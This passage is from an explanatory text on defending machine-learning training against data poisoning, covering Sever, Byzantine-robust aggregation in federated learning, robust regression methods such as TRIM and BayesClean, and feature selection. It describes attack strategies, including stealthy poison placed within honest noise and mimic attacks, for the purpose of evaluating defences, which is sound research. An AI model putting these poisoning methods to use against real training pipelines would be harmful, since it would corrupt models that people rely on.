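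A short calculation shows why the trained model is a good place to look. Training stops where the average gradient is about zero. Suppose poison has pulled the model away from the honest optimum, so that the honest gradients average $g$ instead of zero. The poisoned gradients, with average $p$, must cancel them:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,g + \epsilon\,p = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = -\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\,g.$$

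At a 5% poisoning rate, $p$ is 19 times as long as $g$ and points the opposite way. The poison adds at least $\epsilon\|p\|^2 = (1-\epsilon)^2\|g\|^2/\epsilon$ to the average squared gradient in that direction. If the filter finds no direction with a variance much above some limit $\sigma^2$, then $\|g\|$ is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$.

Sever has a guarantee of the same form. With probability at least 90%, it returns parameters at which the true loss, averaged over the honest distribution, has a slope of at most order $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$. The number of parameters does not appear in this limit. The guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces clean examples as well as adding new ones. The theorem assumes that the honest gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, at every allowed parameter setting. It also assumes there is enough honest data for the average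 gradient of that data to be within $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$ of the true one.

If the loss is convex, with a single valley, a shallow slope means that the model is close to the best achievable loss. A neural network's loss has many flat places, some of which correspond to poor models, so a shallow slope is little evidence of accuracy. The guarantee can be weak even for simple models. For a classifier trained with the hinge loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an excess loss of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1% of the data poisoned, that is about 0.32 before constants, while a useless model that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. Their theorem for linear regression requires on the order of $d^5/\epsilon^2$ examples. With 410 features, $d^5$ alone exceeds 10 trillion.

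### Sever on spam and drug data

The experiments therefore have to show whether Sever works at ordinary sample sizes. Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed share of the examples in each, choosing those with the highest scores. They compared it with methods that remove examples with unusual features, large losses or long gradients, and with fitting models to many random subsamples and keeping the best fit. They measured the amount of poison as a share of the clean data.

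The spam data came from the Enron email collection and had 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The attacks used a published method for getting past common outlier filters, run with 96 settings. With 1% poison, about 41 emails, the worst attack on Sever raised its test error from 3% to 7.3%. The other methods had test errors of 13.4% to 20.5%.

With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. In six attacks, the first round of filtering missed some poisoned emails because the poisoned model classified them correctly, with zero loss and zero gradient. The model started to misclassify them only after other poison was removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks. But the researchers added that round after seeing the attacks, so the result does not show how well Sever would do against an attacker who plans for three rounds.

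The drug-design data had 3,084 training compounds with 410 features each, and the model predicted how strongly each compound acts on a protein. The attack pushed the model towards predicting zero for every compound. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. Sever had an advantage only above about 5.5% poison. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean compounds, which gave the poison more weight.

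The researchers gave Sever an advantage by using the true poisoning rate to set the share of points it removed. In the drug experiment, it removed about twice as many points as the attacker had added, so at least about half of the removed points were honest. The researchers tuned the attacks' settings to hurt Sever as much as possible, and its error stayed fairly low, but the attacks themselves were built to defeat simpler filters.

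### When some of the machines are hostile

Developers often spread training over many machines. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to the machines, each machine computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages the gradients. In federated learning, the machines belong to the people or companies who own the data, such as phone users or banks. The data never leave the machines, so the server receives only the gradients and cannot inspect the examples. A participant who controls a machine can send any vector in place of its gradient, including one that no dataset could produce. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour Byzantine, whether it comes from an attack or a fault.

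*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one hostile machine can control any weighted average. If the hostile machine knows what the others will send, it can send a vector that makes the average equal any chosen value.

Krum picks one of the submitted vectors instead of averaging them. With $n$ machines of which at most $f$ are hostile, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and chooses the vector with the lowest score. The score must leave out more distant vectors. Otherwise, some hostile machines could submit faraway vectors to shift the overall average, and another could submit that shifted average, which would get the lowest score.

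Krum may still choose a hostile vector, but only one that lies close to many honest ones. The proof requires $2f+2<n$ and a gradient that is large compared with the honest machines' random errors. With five machines and one attacker, the gradient must be more than four times as long as the typical error. That condition fails late in training, when the gradient approaches zero, unless each machine averages over many examples. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, for a slight variant of Krum and any hostile minority, the squared error is at most $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean. The multiplier is 8 with one hostile machine in five and 33 with nine in twenty.

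In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) have the server take either the median or the trimmed mean of the submitted values, separately for each coordinate.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and five machines send gradients. The four honest machines send A = (1.0, 2.0), B = (1.2, 1.8), C = (0.8, 2.2) and D = (1.1, 2.1), and the hostile machine sends E = (−10, −20). With five machines and one hostile, Krum scores each gradient by adding the squared distances to its $5-1-2=2$ nearest neighbours. For A, these are 0.02 to D and 0.08 to B, so A scores 0.10. D scores 0.12, B and C each score 0.18, and E scores about 1,206. Krum chooses A because it has the lowest score.

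| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest four | (1.03, 2.03) |
| Average of all five | (−1.18, −2.38) |
| Median of each coordinate | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | (0.97, 1.97) |
| Krum | (1.0, 2.0) |

The plain average would move the model in the wrong direction. All three robust rules give almost the right step.

Yin and colleagues also calculate how accurate the trained model can be. With $m$ machines, $n$ examples on each and a hostile share $\alpha$, the trimmed mean reaches an error of order

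$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

for strongly convex losses, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dimension. No method can improve on this rate. The second term is ordinary sampling error, and the first is the effect of the attack. More data on each machine reduces both, because honest gradients then lie closer together and leave less room to hide. The median adds a further term of order $1/n$ but does not need an estimate of $\alpha$, whereas the trimmed mean must trim at least that share from each end.

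To test the median and the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines. Two of the machines were hostile. They relabelled every digit $y$ as $9-y$, then correctly computed gradients from the false labels. With a simple linear classifier, the attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

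Their analysis assumes fairly well-behaved gradients in each coordinate. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error of both rules can reach $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), while the best methods limit it to $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$. For a model with a million parameters, the first error is 1,000 times the second.

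### Capping one example's influence

Gradient clipping is simpler than any of these rules. The defender picks a maximum length $C$ and shortens every longer gradient to that length without changing its direction:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

If each example's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most $C$, no example in a batch of $n$ can contribute more than $C/n$ to the average, and an attacker who replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the examples can move the average by at most $2\epsilon C$. Differential privacy adds random noise to the clipped gradients, and the clipping and noise together provably limit what the trained model can learn from one example.

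With $C=3$ in the example above, the four honest gradients are short enough to stay unchanged, and the hostile one shrinks to about (−1.3, −2.7). The average becomes (0.55, 1.08), which points the right way but is only about half as long as it should be.

Each example's gradient has to be clipped before the gradients are averaged. Many developers clip a batch's average gradient to keep training stable, but this does not limit the gradient of any single example. The poisoned average (−1.18, −2.38) has a length of 2.7, so a cap of 3 on the average would leave it unchanged.

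Clipping also fails against poisoned gradients of ordinary length. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the poison lies no further out than the honest points, so a cap high enough to leave those points unchanged doesn't affect the poison either. A lower cap would limit the poison but also shorten honest gradients, especially those of rare or difficult examples, which are often the longest.

### Small shifts that add up

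Clipping and the robust rules limit what an attacker can do in one round, but training may take thousands of rounds. Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the machines always report a value 0.5 too low. No single report looks suspicious. In every round, the average is 0.1 too low and the median is about 0.32 too low, so the median is the worse choice here.

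Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule that treats each round separately can avoid this problem, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. With a hostile share $\delta$ and honest gradients of variance $\sigma^2$, the attacker can keep the loss above its minimum by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training lasts. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves, so the attacker can do more damage when the loss is flatter.

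Their remedy is momentum. Each machine sends a running average of its own gradients, $m_t = (1-\beta)g_t + \beta m_{t-1}$, instead of its latest gradient. With $\beta=0.9$ this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Honest errors differ from round to round and mostly cancel, so in the example their standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.23. The hostile shift is the same every round, so it stays at 0.5. That is now more than two standard deviations, which makes the shift easier to detect. Even if no rule removes it, it moves the median by only 0.07.

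Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, which limits each vector's distance from the previous round's result instead of limiting the vector's length. In the five-vector example, if the previous result was (1, 2) and the limit is 0.5, the new result is (0.98, 1.93). They tested several rules on a set of small photographs, using 25 machines, of which 11 were hostile in one attack and 5 in the others. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests. The theorem for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It covers hostile shares up to 10%, and at 10% its bound on the error is 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors.

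Momentum helps only if the same machines stay hostile and the server can recognise them from round to round, so an attacker who can keep switching identities can evade it. Momentum also suits a data centre better than a phone network, where the server may select a given phone so rarely that its past gradients are out of date.

### Honest participants who look like outliers

In federated learning, honest participants may have very different data, and therefore different gradients. For example, one phone's owner may write in Finnish while another types mostly numbers. A rule that favours gradients near the middle of the group discards the unusual ones, even when they are honest. If half the machines honestly report +1 and the other half −1, the average is 0, but Krum returns either +1 or −1 because it selects one of the reported gradients.

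Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the damage on handwritten digits. In one test nobody attacked, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, 5 of 25 machines ran a "mimic attack", all copying one honest machine. The copies are valid gradients, so no test on the vectors can identify them as hostile, but they make one participant's data look far more typical than it is. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

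| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median of each coordinate | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

When the machines had different data, every defence did worse under the mimic attack than no defence, though centred clipping lost only about one percentage point.

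To reduce this problem, Karimireddy and colleagues use bucketing, which divides the updates at random into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Each average combines several participants' data, so the variance between averages is lower than between individual updates by a factor of $s$. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so the hostile share may also rise by a factor of $s$. If 5 of 25 machines are hostile, pairs give 13 groups, of which at most 5 (38%) contain an attacker. Groups of three give only 9 groups, and if 5 of those contain an attacker, the attackers have a majority.

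The researchers report large gains from combining bucketing with momentum. They also prove that when honest participants' data differ enough, it may be impossible for any method to reach the exact optimum, because a hostile participant can behave exactly like an honest one with rare data.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

In the experiments so far, the attacker controlled 5% to 44% of the machines. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic for large federated systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of participants for an attacker who only corrupts the data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the software and sends arbitrary updates. At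 their price of about $25 for a phone to tamper with, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of avoiding detection.

They tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own against plain averaging, with these shares of hostile participants. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
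| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even plain averaging is highly robust seems too generous, since two of the models lost 9 or 10 percentage points of accuracy when one participant in 10,000 was hostile. They argue more convincingly for simple defences. With a robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of participants were hostile. Norm-bounding, which limits the size of each participant's update, protected the models as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also worked well against corrupted data, because the attack depended on hostile devices holding far more data than ordinary ones.

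These results are consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one machine can ruin an average, because the proof concerns an attacker who takes part in every round and knows all the honest updates. If a server selects 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are hostile, a hostile phone is selected in only about one round in 200 and sees little of what the others send.

The low shares are the weakest part of the argument, because they are based on surveys and discussions with experts, not on measurements of real attacks. Two of the four researchers also worked at Google, which runs such a system. The low shares depend on the operator being able to keep out large numbers of fake accounts. The experiments cover only indiscriminate attacks, not backdoors.

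More recent work considers attackers whom none of these rules can stop. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, lists weak defences against a hostile server as one of the main gaps. Such a server can change the weight given to each participant, send different models to different people, or help hostile participants plant a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already suggested that anyone able to control a tenth of all phones, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the server too. The survey reviews earlier studies, so it does not test whether their low estimates of the number of hostile participants are right.

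*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* also finds no common framework that combines robustness with privacy and accountability. The aims conflict. Many federated systems protect participants' data with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Krum and the median need to compare individual updates, which the encryption hides. Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation because each device can shorten its own update before encrypting it, but the server then needs proof that a hostile device has done so.

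## Can a regression model learn to ignore the points that do not fit?

A regression model predicts a number, such as a drug dose or a house price. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$. A training point's residual is the difference between its actual response $y$ and the prediction. The robust rules for training compare whole gradients, but a defender can also use the residuals alone, and remove the points that the model fits badly or limit their influence. However, the defender has to measure the residuals from some fitted model, and the poisoned points have already influenced that fit.

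Ordinary regression uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals. With one feature, the best line makes the residuals $r_i$ sum to zero and the products $r_i x_i$ sum to zero. Each point therefore pulls on the slope in proportion to its residual multiplied by its feature value. An attacker can increase that pull with a false response or with an extreme feature value, which gives the point what statisticians call leverage.

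Two small datasets show how the effect of bad points on least squares depends on their features. Both contain eight clean points on the line $y=2x$, for $x=1$ to $8$, and two bad ones. In dataset A the bad points are (4, 20) and (5, 20), which have ordinary features but responses that are too high. Least squares gives $y=1.98x+2.31$, which has nearly the right slope but is more than 2 too high. In dataset B both bad points are at (12, 0), where the true line would give 24. Least squares gives $y=-0.18x+8.29$, which slopes the wrong way.

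### Huber regression and RANSAC

Huber regression applies Huber's loss to the residuals instead of squaring them. With $k=1$, this works very well on dataset A and gives $y=2x+0.25$.

Huber regression fails on dataset B. The flat line $y=7$ minimises the total Huber loss at 43, while the true line has a loss of 47. Huber's loss caps the residual but not the feature that multiplies it, so each bad point still pulls on the slope with a strength of 12. Huber regression is therefore robust to false responses, but much less robust to an attacker who also chooses the features.

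RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, dates from 1981. To fit a line, it draws two points at random, puts a line through them and counts how many other points lie within a set tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the line with the highest count. In both datasets, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, and each gives exactly $y=2x$, which all eight clean points fit. RANSAC therefore finds this line easily, even with the leverage points in dataset B.

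RANSAC needs a sample free of poison, and larger models need larger samples. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested RANSAC with samples of 25 points or more. If 20% of the data are poison, a random sample of 25 is clean about once in 265 draws. A linear model with 275 features has 276 parameters, so it needs a sample of at least 276 points, which would be clean less than once in $10^{26}$ draws.

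Both methods also depend on bad points lying far from the line, but real data are noisy enough that an attacker can place them closer. Suppose honest points scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 1, and the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker supplies 30% of the data, all of it at $x=2$ and exactly 1 above the true line. About 16% of honest points lie further above the line than that, so no single poisoned point looks odd. But because the poison is all on the same side, it pulls the least squares line up by 0.68 at $x=2$, which leaves the line only 0.32 below the poisoned points. Huber regression with $k=1.5$ gives these points full weight, and RANSAC with any tolerance above 1 counts them as support for the true line and for lines somewhat above it.

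### TRIM: fit, discard, refit

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM to defend regression models against deliberate poisoning rather than accidental errors in the data. It uses an older idea from robust statistics, a loss that leaves out the worst-fitting points. Suppose the training set has $n$ clean points and $p$ poisoned ones, and the defender knows both numbers.

1. Draw $n$ of the $n+p$ points at random and fit the model to them.
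2. Compute the residuals of all $n+p$ points.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those points and return to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

The loss cannot rise from one round to the next, because step 3 picks the best points for the current model and step 4 picks the best model for the current points. There are only finitely many ways to choose $n$ points, so the procedure always stops. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

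TRIM succeeds on one of the two small datasets and fails on the other. For simplicity, both runs begin with the least-squares fit to all ten points instead of a fit to eight random points. On dataset A, the clean points have residuals between −2.3 and −2.1, and the bad points have residuals of 9.8 and 7.8. TRIM discards both bad points in the first round, and the refit gives $y=2x$ exactly.

On dataset B the residuals look like this.

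| Point | Residual from first fit | Residual from second fit |
|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | −6.11 | −5.24 |
| $x=2$ | −3.93 | −2.81 |
| $x=3$ | −1.75 | −0.38 |
| $x=4$ | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| $x=5$ | 2.62 | 4.48 |
| $x=6$ | 4.80 | 6.91 |
| $x=7$ | 6.98 | 9.34 |
| $x=8$ | 9.16 | 11.77 |
| Both bad points | −6.11 | −2.50 |

The bad points have tilted the line so far that the clean points at $x=7$ and $x=8$ now fit worst. TRIM discards those two and refits, which gives $y=-0.43x+7.67$. The same two clean points still have the largest residuals, so the next round changes nothing and the procedure stops. TRIM has made the model worse, raising the mean squared error on the eight clean points from 27.3 with plain least squares to 41.7.

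The random start in the published algorithm would help here. More than a quarter of the 45 possible starting sets lead to the true line. That line has zero loss, so a defender who ran TRIM several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss would soon find it. Restarts are less useful on large datasets. With 1,000 clean points and 250 poisoned ones, nearly every random set of 1,000 contains between 185 and 215 poisoned points, so each run starts from a similar fit.

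### What the theorem covers

Let $\alpha=p/n$, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if $\hat\theta$ is the best possible solution to TRIM's problem, over all models and all choices of $n$ points, then there is a set $D'$ of at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points with

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)\mathcal{L}(D,\theta^\star).$$

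MSE is the mean squared error, and $\mathcal{L}(D,\theta^\star)$ is the training loss the defender would have reached on the clean data $D$ alone. The factor is 1.25 at $\alpha=0.2$ (a poisoning rate of 16.7%) and 1.33 at $\alpha=0.25$ (a poisoning rate of 20%).

The proof starts from the fact that the clean data are one of the sets of $n$ points that TRIM could keep, so the best solution has a loss no higher than $\mathcal{L}(D,\theta^\star)$. At most $\alpha n$ of the points it keeps are poison, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean. The total squared error of these clean points is at most the total for all the kept points, and dividing that total by $(1-\alpha)n$ instead of $n$ gives a factor of $1/(1-\alpha) = 1+\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The theorem's main strength is that it holds however the attacker chose the poison and however the clean data are distributed.

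But the theorem applies only to the best solution overall, and TRIM may stop at a worse one. In dataset B, for example, the clean loss is zero, so by the theorem the best solution fits at least six clean points perfectly, which only the true line does. TRIM stopped at a set with a mean squared error of 15. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution.

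They treat a second gap more lightly. The bound covers only the clean points in $D'$, and they argue that the error on the rest should be similar because all the clean points come from the same distribution. That would be reasonable if $D'$ were a random sample, but the attacker influences which points it contains. Suppose that 80 of 100 honest patients lack a certain gene variant and 20 have it, and that doses vary a little within each group. The attacker adds 20 false patients with the variant, all with the same absurd dose. A model that predicts this dose for carriers fits the false patients perfectly, whereas fitting the honest carriers would leave some error because their doses vary. The best solution therefore keeps the false patients and discards all 20 honest carriers. The bound still holds for the 80 honest patients who remain, but the model predicts the absurd dose for every future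 carrier.

### Drug doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three prediction problems. The first was to predict the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from patients' medical and genetic details. The other two were to predict interest rates on loans from an online lending platform and the sale prices of houses. After preparation, the datasets had 167, 89 and 275 features respectively. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and averaged the results of five runs. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20%. The strongest attack adjusted the poisoned records step by step to raise the trained model's error, starting from points with responses at the edge of the permitted range.

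Without a defence, the attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and at least 359% for a tenth. These figures are for LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. Even at 8%, the attack changed the dose by 75% or more for half of the patients.

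The older methods did badly. With ridge regression, which also penalises large weights but keeps all the features, the attack raised the error on house prices 60-fold. Huber regression increased the error to 3.28 times that of the undefended model. RANSAC reduced the error, but only to 4.66 times the error on clean data. Another robust regression method has a proof to support it but assumes uncorrelated features. Real features are correlated, and in the worst case the method's error was more than 63,000 times that of an undefended model.

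TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's for both ridge regression and LASSO on all three datasets, except for LASSO on house prices, where the error was 6.4% lower. It was also the fastest defence, taking about 0.02 seconds on the house price dataset.

Two features of the experiment favoured TRIM. The researchers gave it the exact number of points to discard, and they designed the attacks to damage undefended models, without trying to keep residuals small. They describe the poisoned points as similar to the honest data. One of their attacks does copy the data's mean and covariance, but it then moves every feature and response to one end of its range, which makes the points much easier to reject.

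*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tests a different attack on the warfarin data, with a poisoning rate of 2%. A single contributor could poison about that much, since the data came from 59 contributors who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. The attacker knows nothing about the model and keeps the features of realistic patients, but gives them doses from the wrong end of the permitted range. The table shows the mean absolute error of the predicted dose.

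| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Small neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |

Huber regression was barely affected, although it failed in the earlier tests. Differences between the attacks explain most of this. Müller and colleagues' poison has false responses and ordinary features, as in dataset A, while Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose the features too. Müller and colleagues also used a much smaller share of poison. Huber regression may be good enough for a defender who can verify the features but not the responses, and it needs no estimate of the poisoning rate.

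TRIM needs an estimate of the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and Müller and colleagues show that guessing too high or too low raises its error. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses and compares the training loss. While extreme points remain, each larger guess reduces the loss a lot. Once they are gone, further trimming reduces it only slightly, so iTrim stops at the first guess where the improvement falls below a small threshold. On 26 datasets it did consistently better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. But the method relies on the poisoned points having a large loss. If they lie close to the regression line, the loss should not level off so sharply when they are removed.

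### Poison that fits

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who wants to stay hidden. They reason that a defender who notices an attack may throw away the whole training set, so an attacker may do better with many slightly wrong points than with a few extreme ones. Controlling many points is plausible when the data come from sensors, because devices from the same supplier tend to share weaknesses, and taking over more of them takes little extra effort.

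Their attacker maximises

$$\lambda\,(\text{model error}) - (1-\lambda)\,(\text{risk of detection}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between damage and stealth. At $\lambda=1$ only damage counts. To measure the risk, they draw two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one residual standard deviation above and below it. The risk is lowest when all the poison lies on one of these two lines, and so well within the scatter of the honest data.

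The earlier example with 30% poison at $x=2$ has this form, and applying TRIM to it makes the fit worse. The poison is 0.32 from the fitted line. If TRIM discards the 30% of points with the largest residuals, it discards everything more than about 0.83 from the line, and all of those points are clean. The poison's share of the remaining data rises from 30% to 43%, and the next fit is about 0.9 too high at $x=2$, compared with 0.68 before trimming. TRIM is given the exact poisoning rate in this example, so a wrong estimate of that rate did not cause the failure.

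Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 points, and the attacker replaced up to 45% of them. The researchers compared each defended model with an undefended one trained on the same poisoned data, and averaged the results over ten runs.

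When the attack favoured stealth ($\lambda=0.1$), most defended models had larger errors than the undefended model, including those using TRIM, Huber regression and Sever, which filters by gradients. Huber regression did poorly at every setting on all the datasets except appliances. Against the openly destructive attack ($\lambda=1$), some defences helped only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The results for small neural networks were similar, and on the loan data the defences did worse than they had with linear regression.

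The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. An attacker who also knew the defence could presumably do more damage, so in this respect the results understate the problem.

Other choices make the defences look worse than they might be in use. The researchers set the rival defences to discard 40% of the data whatever the true poisoning rate. At a 10% rate, TRIM would then have to discard at least a third of the honest points. A defender with a better estimate of the rate would discard fewer, though the example above suggests that TRIM would still fail against a large group of well-placed points even with a perfect estimate. Stealthier attacks also did less damage to the undefended model, whose error fell as $\lambda$ fell. When a defended model does worse than an undefended one under a very stealthy attack, the undefended model may not have suffered much.

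### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not need to know how many points to discard. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a spread of plausible weights and narrows it as data arrive. For each input $x$ the model gives a predicted mean $\mu$ and a predictive variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\hat\beta} + x^\top \Sigma\, x.$$

The first term is the noise in the responses, estimated from the training data. The second term is the remaining uncertainty about the weights, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. This term is larger for unusual inputs. BayesClean accepts points within $c_1\sigma$ of the predicted mean, flags those between $c_1\sigma$ and $c_2\sigma$ for inspection, and rejects the rest. The researchers set $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=1.5$ for every dataset and poisoning rate. Nobody inspected the flagged points in the experiments,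 so BayesClean rejected those as well.

With clean data and fixed noise, $\sigma$ shrinks as the dataset grows. Poisoned points that do not follow the honest trend raise the estimated noise, so BayesClean accepts a wider band of points during an attack, while TRIM discards the same number however wide the scatter. BayesClean's main advantage at high poisoning rates is that it rejects fewer honest points when poison has pulled the fitted line away from them. In an artificial example with one feature, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. BayesClean still removed them at 30%.

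On the four real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them once the rate passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted points, also did well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight such points. With neural networks, BayesClean was again most useful when a stealthy attacker controlled much of the data, but the defences often made the model worse.

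With BayesClean, the defender doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate, but $c_1$ and $c_2$ are still guesses. If the residuals of clean points follow a normal distribution, only 38% of them fall within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so a defender who rejected every flagged point would lose most of a clean dataset. The paper's formula also differs from its description in words. The formula compares $|y|$ with $|\mu+c\sigma|$, so for a prediction of 5 with $\sigma=2$ it would accept a response of 0, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

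The band can also include poison. In the example with 30% poison at $x=2$, the poison is 0.32 from the fitted line, and half a standard deviation is about 0.45. A rule that accepts everything within the band would keep all of the poison but only about a third of the clean points, so most of the remaining points would be poison. BayesClean did much better in the published tests, but those attacks did not target its rule. The researchers also scaled all the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean training points, which a real defender would have to estimate from the poisoned set. They leave attacks on that step to future work.

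## Does using fewer features make a model safer?

Besides filtering training examples with methods like TRIM, a defender can limit which features the model uses. For example, a spam filter might start with counts of 5,000 words and keep the 50 that best separate spam from legitimate email. Developers select features mainly to make models easier to interpret and more accurate, since a model with many features and few examples tends to fit chance patterns in the training data. A model with fewer features might also be harder to poison.

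Each feature gives the attacker another direction in which to move the mean. In the earlier example with 100 features, the poison moved the mean by 0.5. If the defender kept only 10 of those features, the same poison would move the mean by 0.16. Features also differ in how easily an attacker can control them. Anyone can add words to an email, but faking the age of the account that sent it is much harder.

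These arguments depend on the attacker having no influence over which features the defender kept. In practice, an algorithm usually picks them from the training data, which the attacker may have poisoned. Xiao and colleagues point out that a spammer could poison the data so that the filter leaves out words that appear often in the spammer's own emails. An attacker could also get the algorithm to select features that are trivial to change later, which would make the model easier to evade.

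### LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net

These three methods fit a linear model $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$ and rank or select features at the same time. They all minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights and $\lambda$ sets its strength. LASSO uses the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\sum_j|w_j|$. Ridge regression uses half the sum of their squares, $\frac12\sum_j w_j^2$. The elastic net mixes the two, with a share $\rho$ for LASSO's penalty and $1-\rho$ for ridge's.

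The difference is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Each weight then depends only on $c_j$, the average product of feature $j$ and the label. LASSO moves $c_j$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and sets the weight to exactly zero if $|c_j|$ is smaller than $\lambda$. Ridge divides $c_j$ by $1+\lambda$, so it shrinks every weight but removes none. To select features with ridge, a defender has to keep the ones with the largest weights. The table shows the weights for four words in a spam filter, with labels of 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$.

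| Word | $c_j$ | LASSO | Elastic net | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| winner | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| offer | 0.18 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

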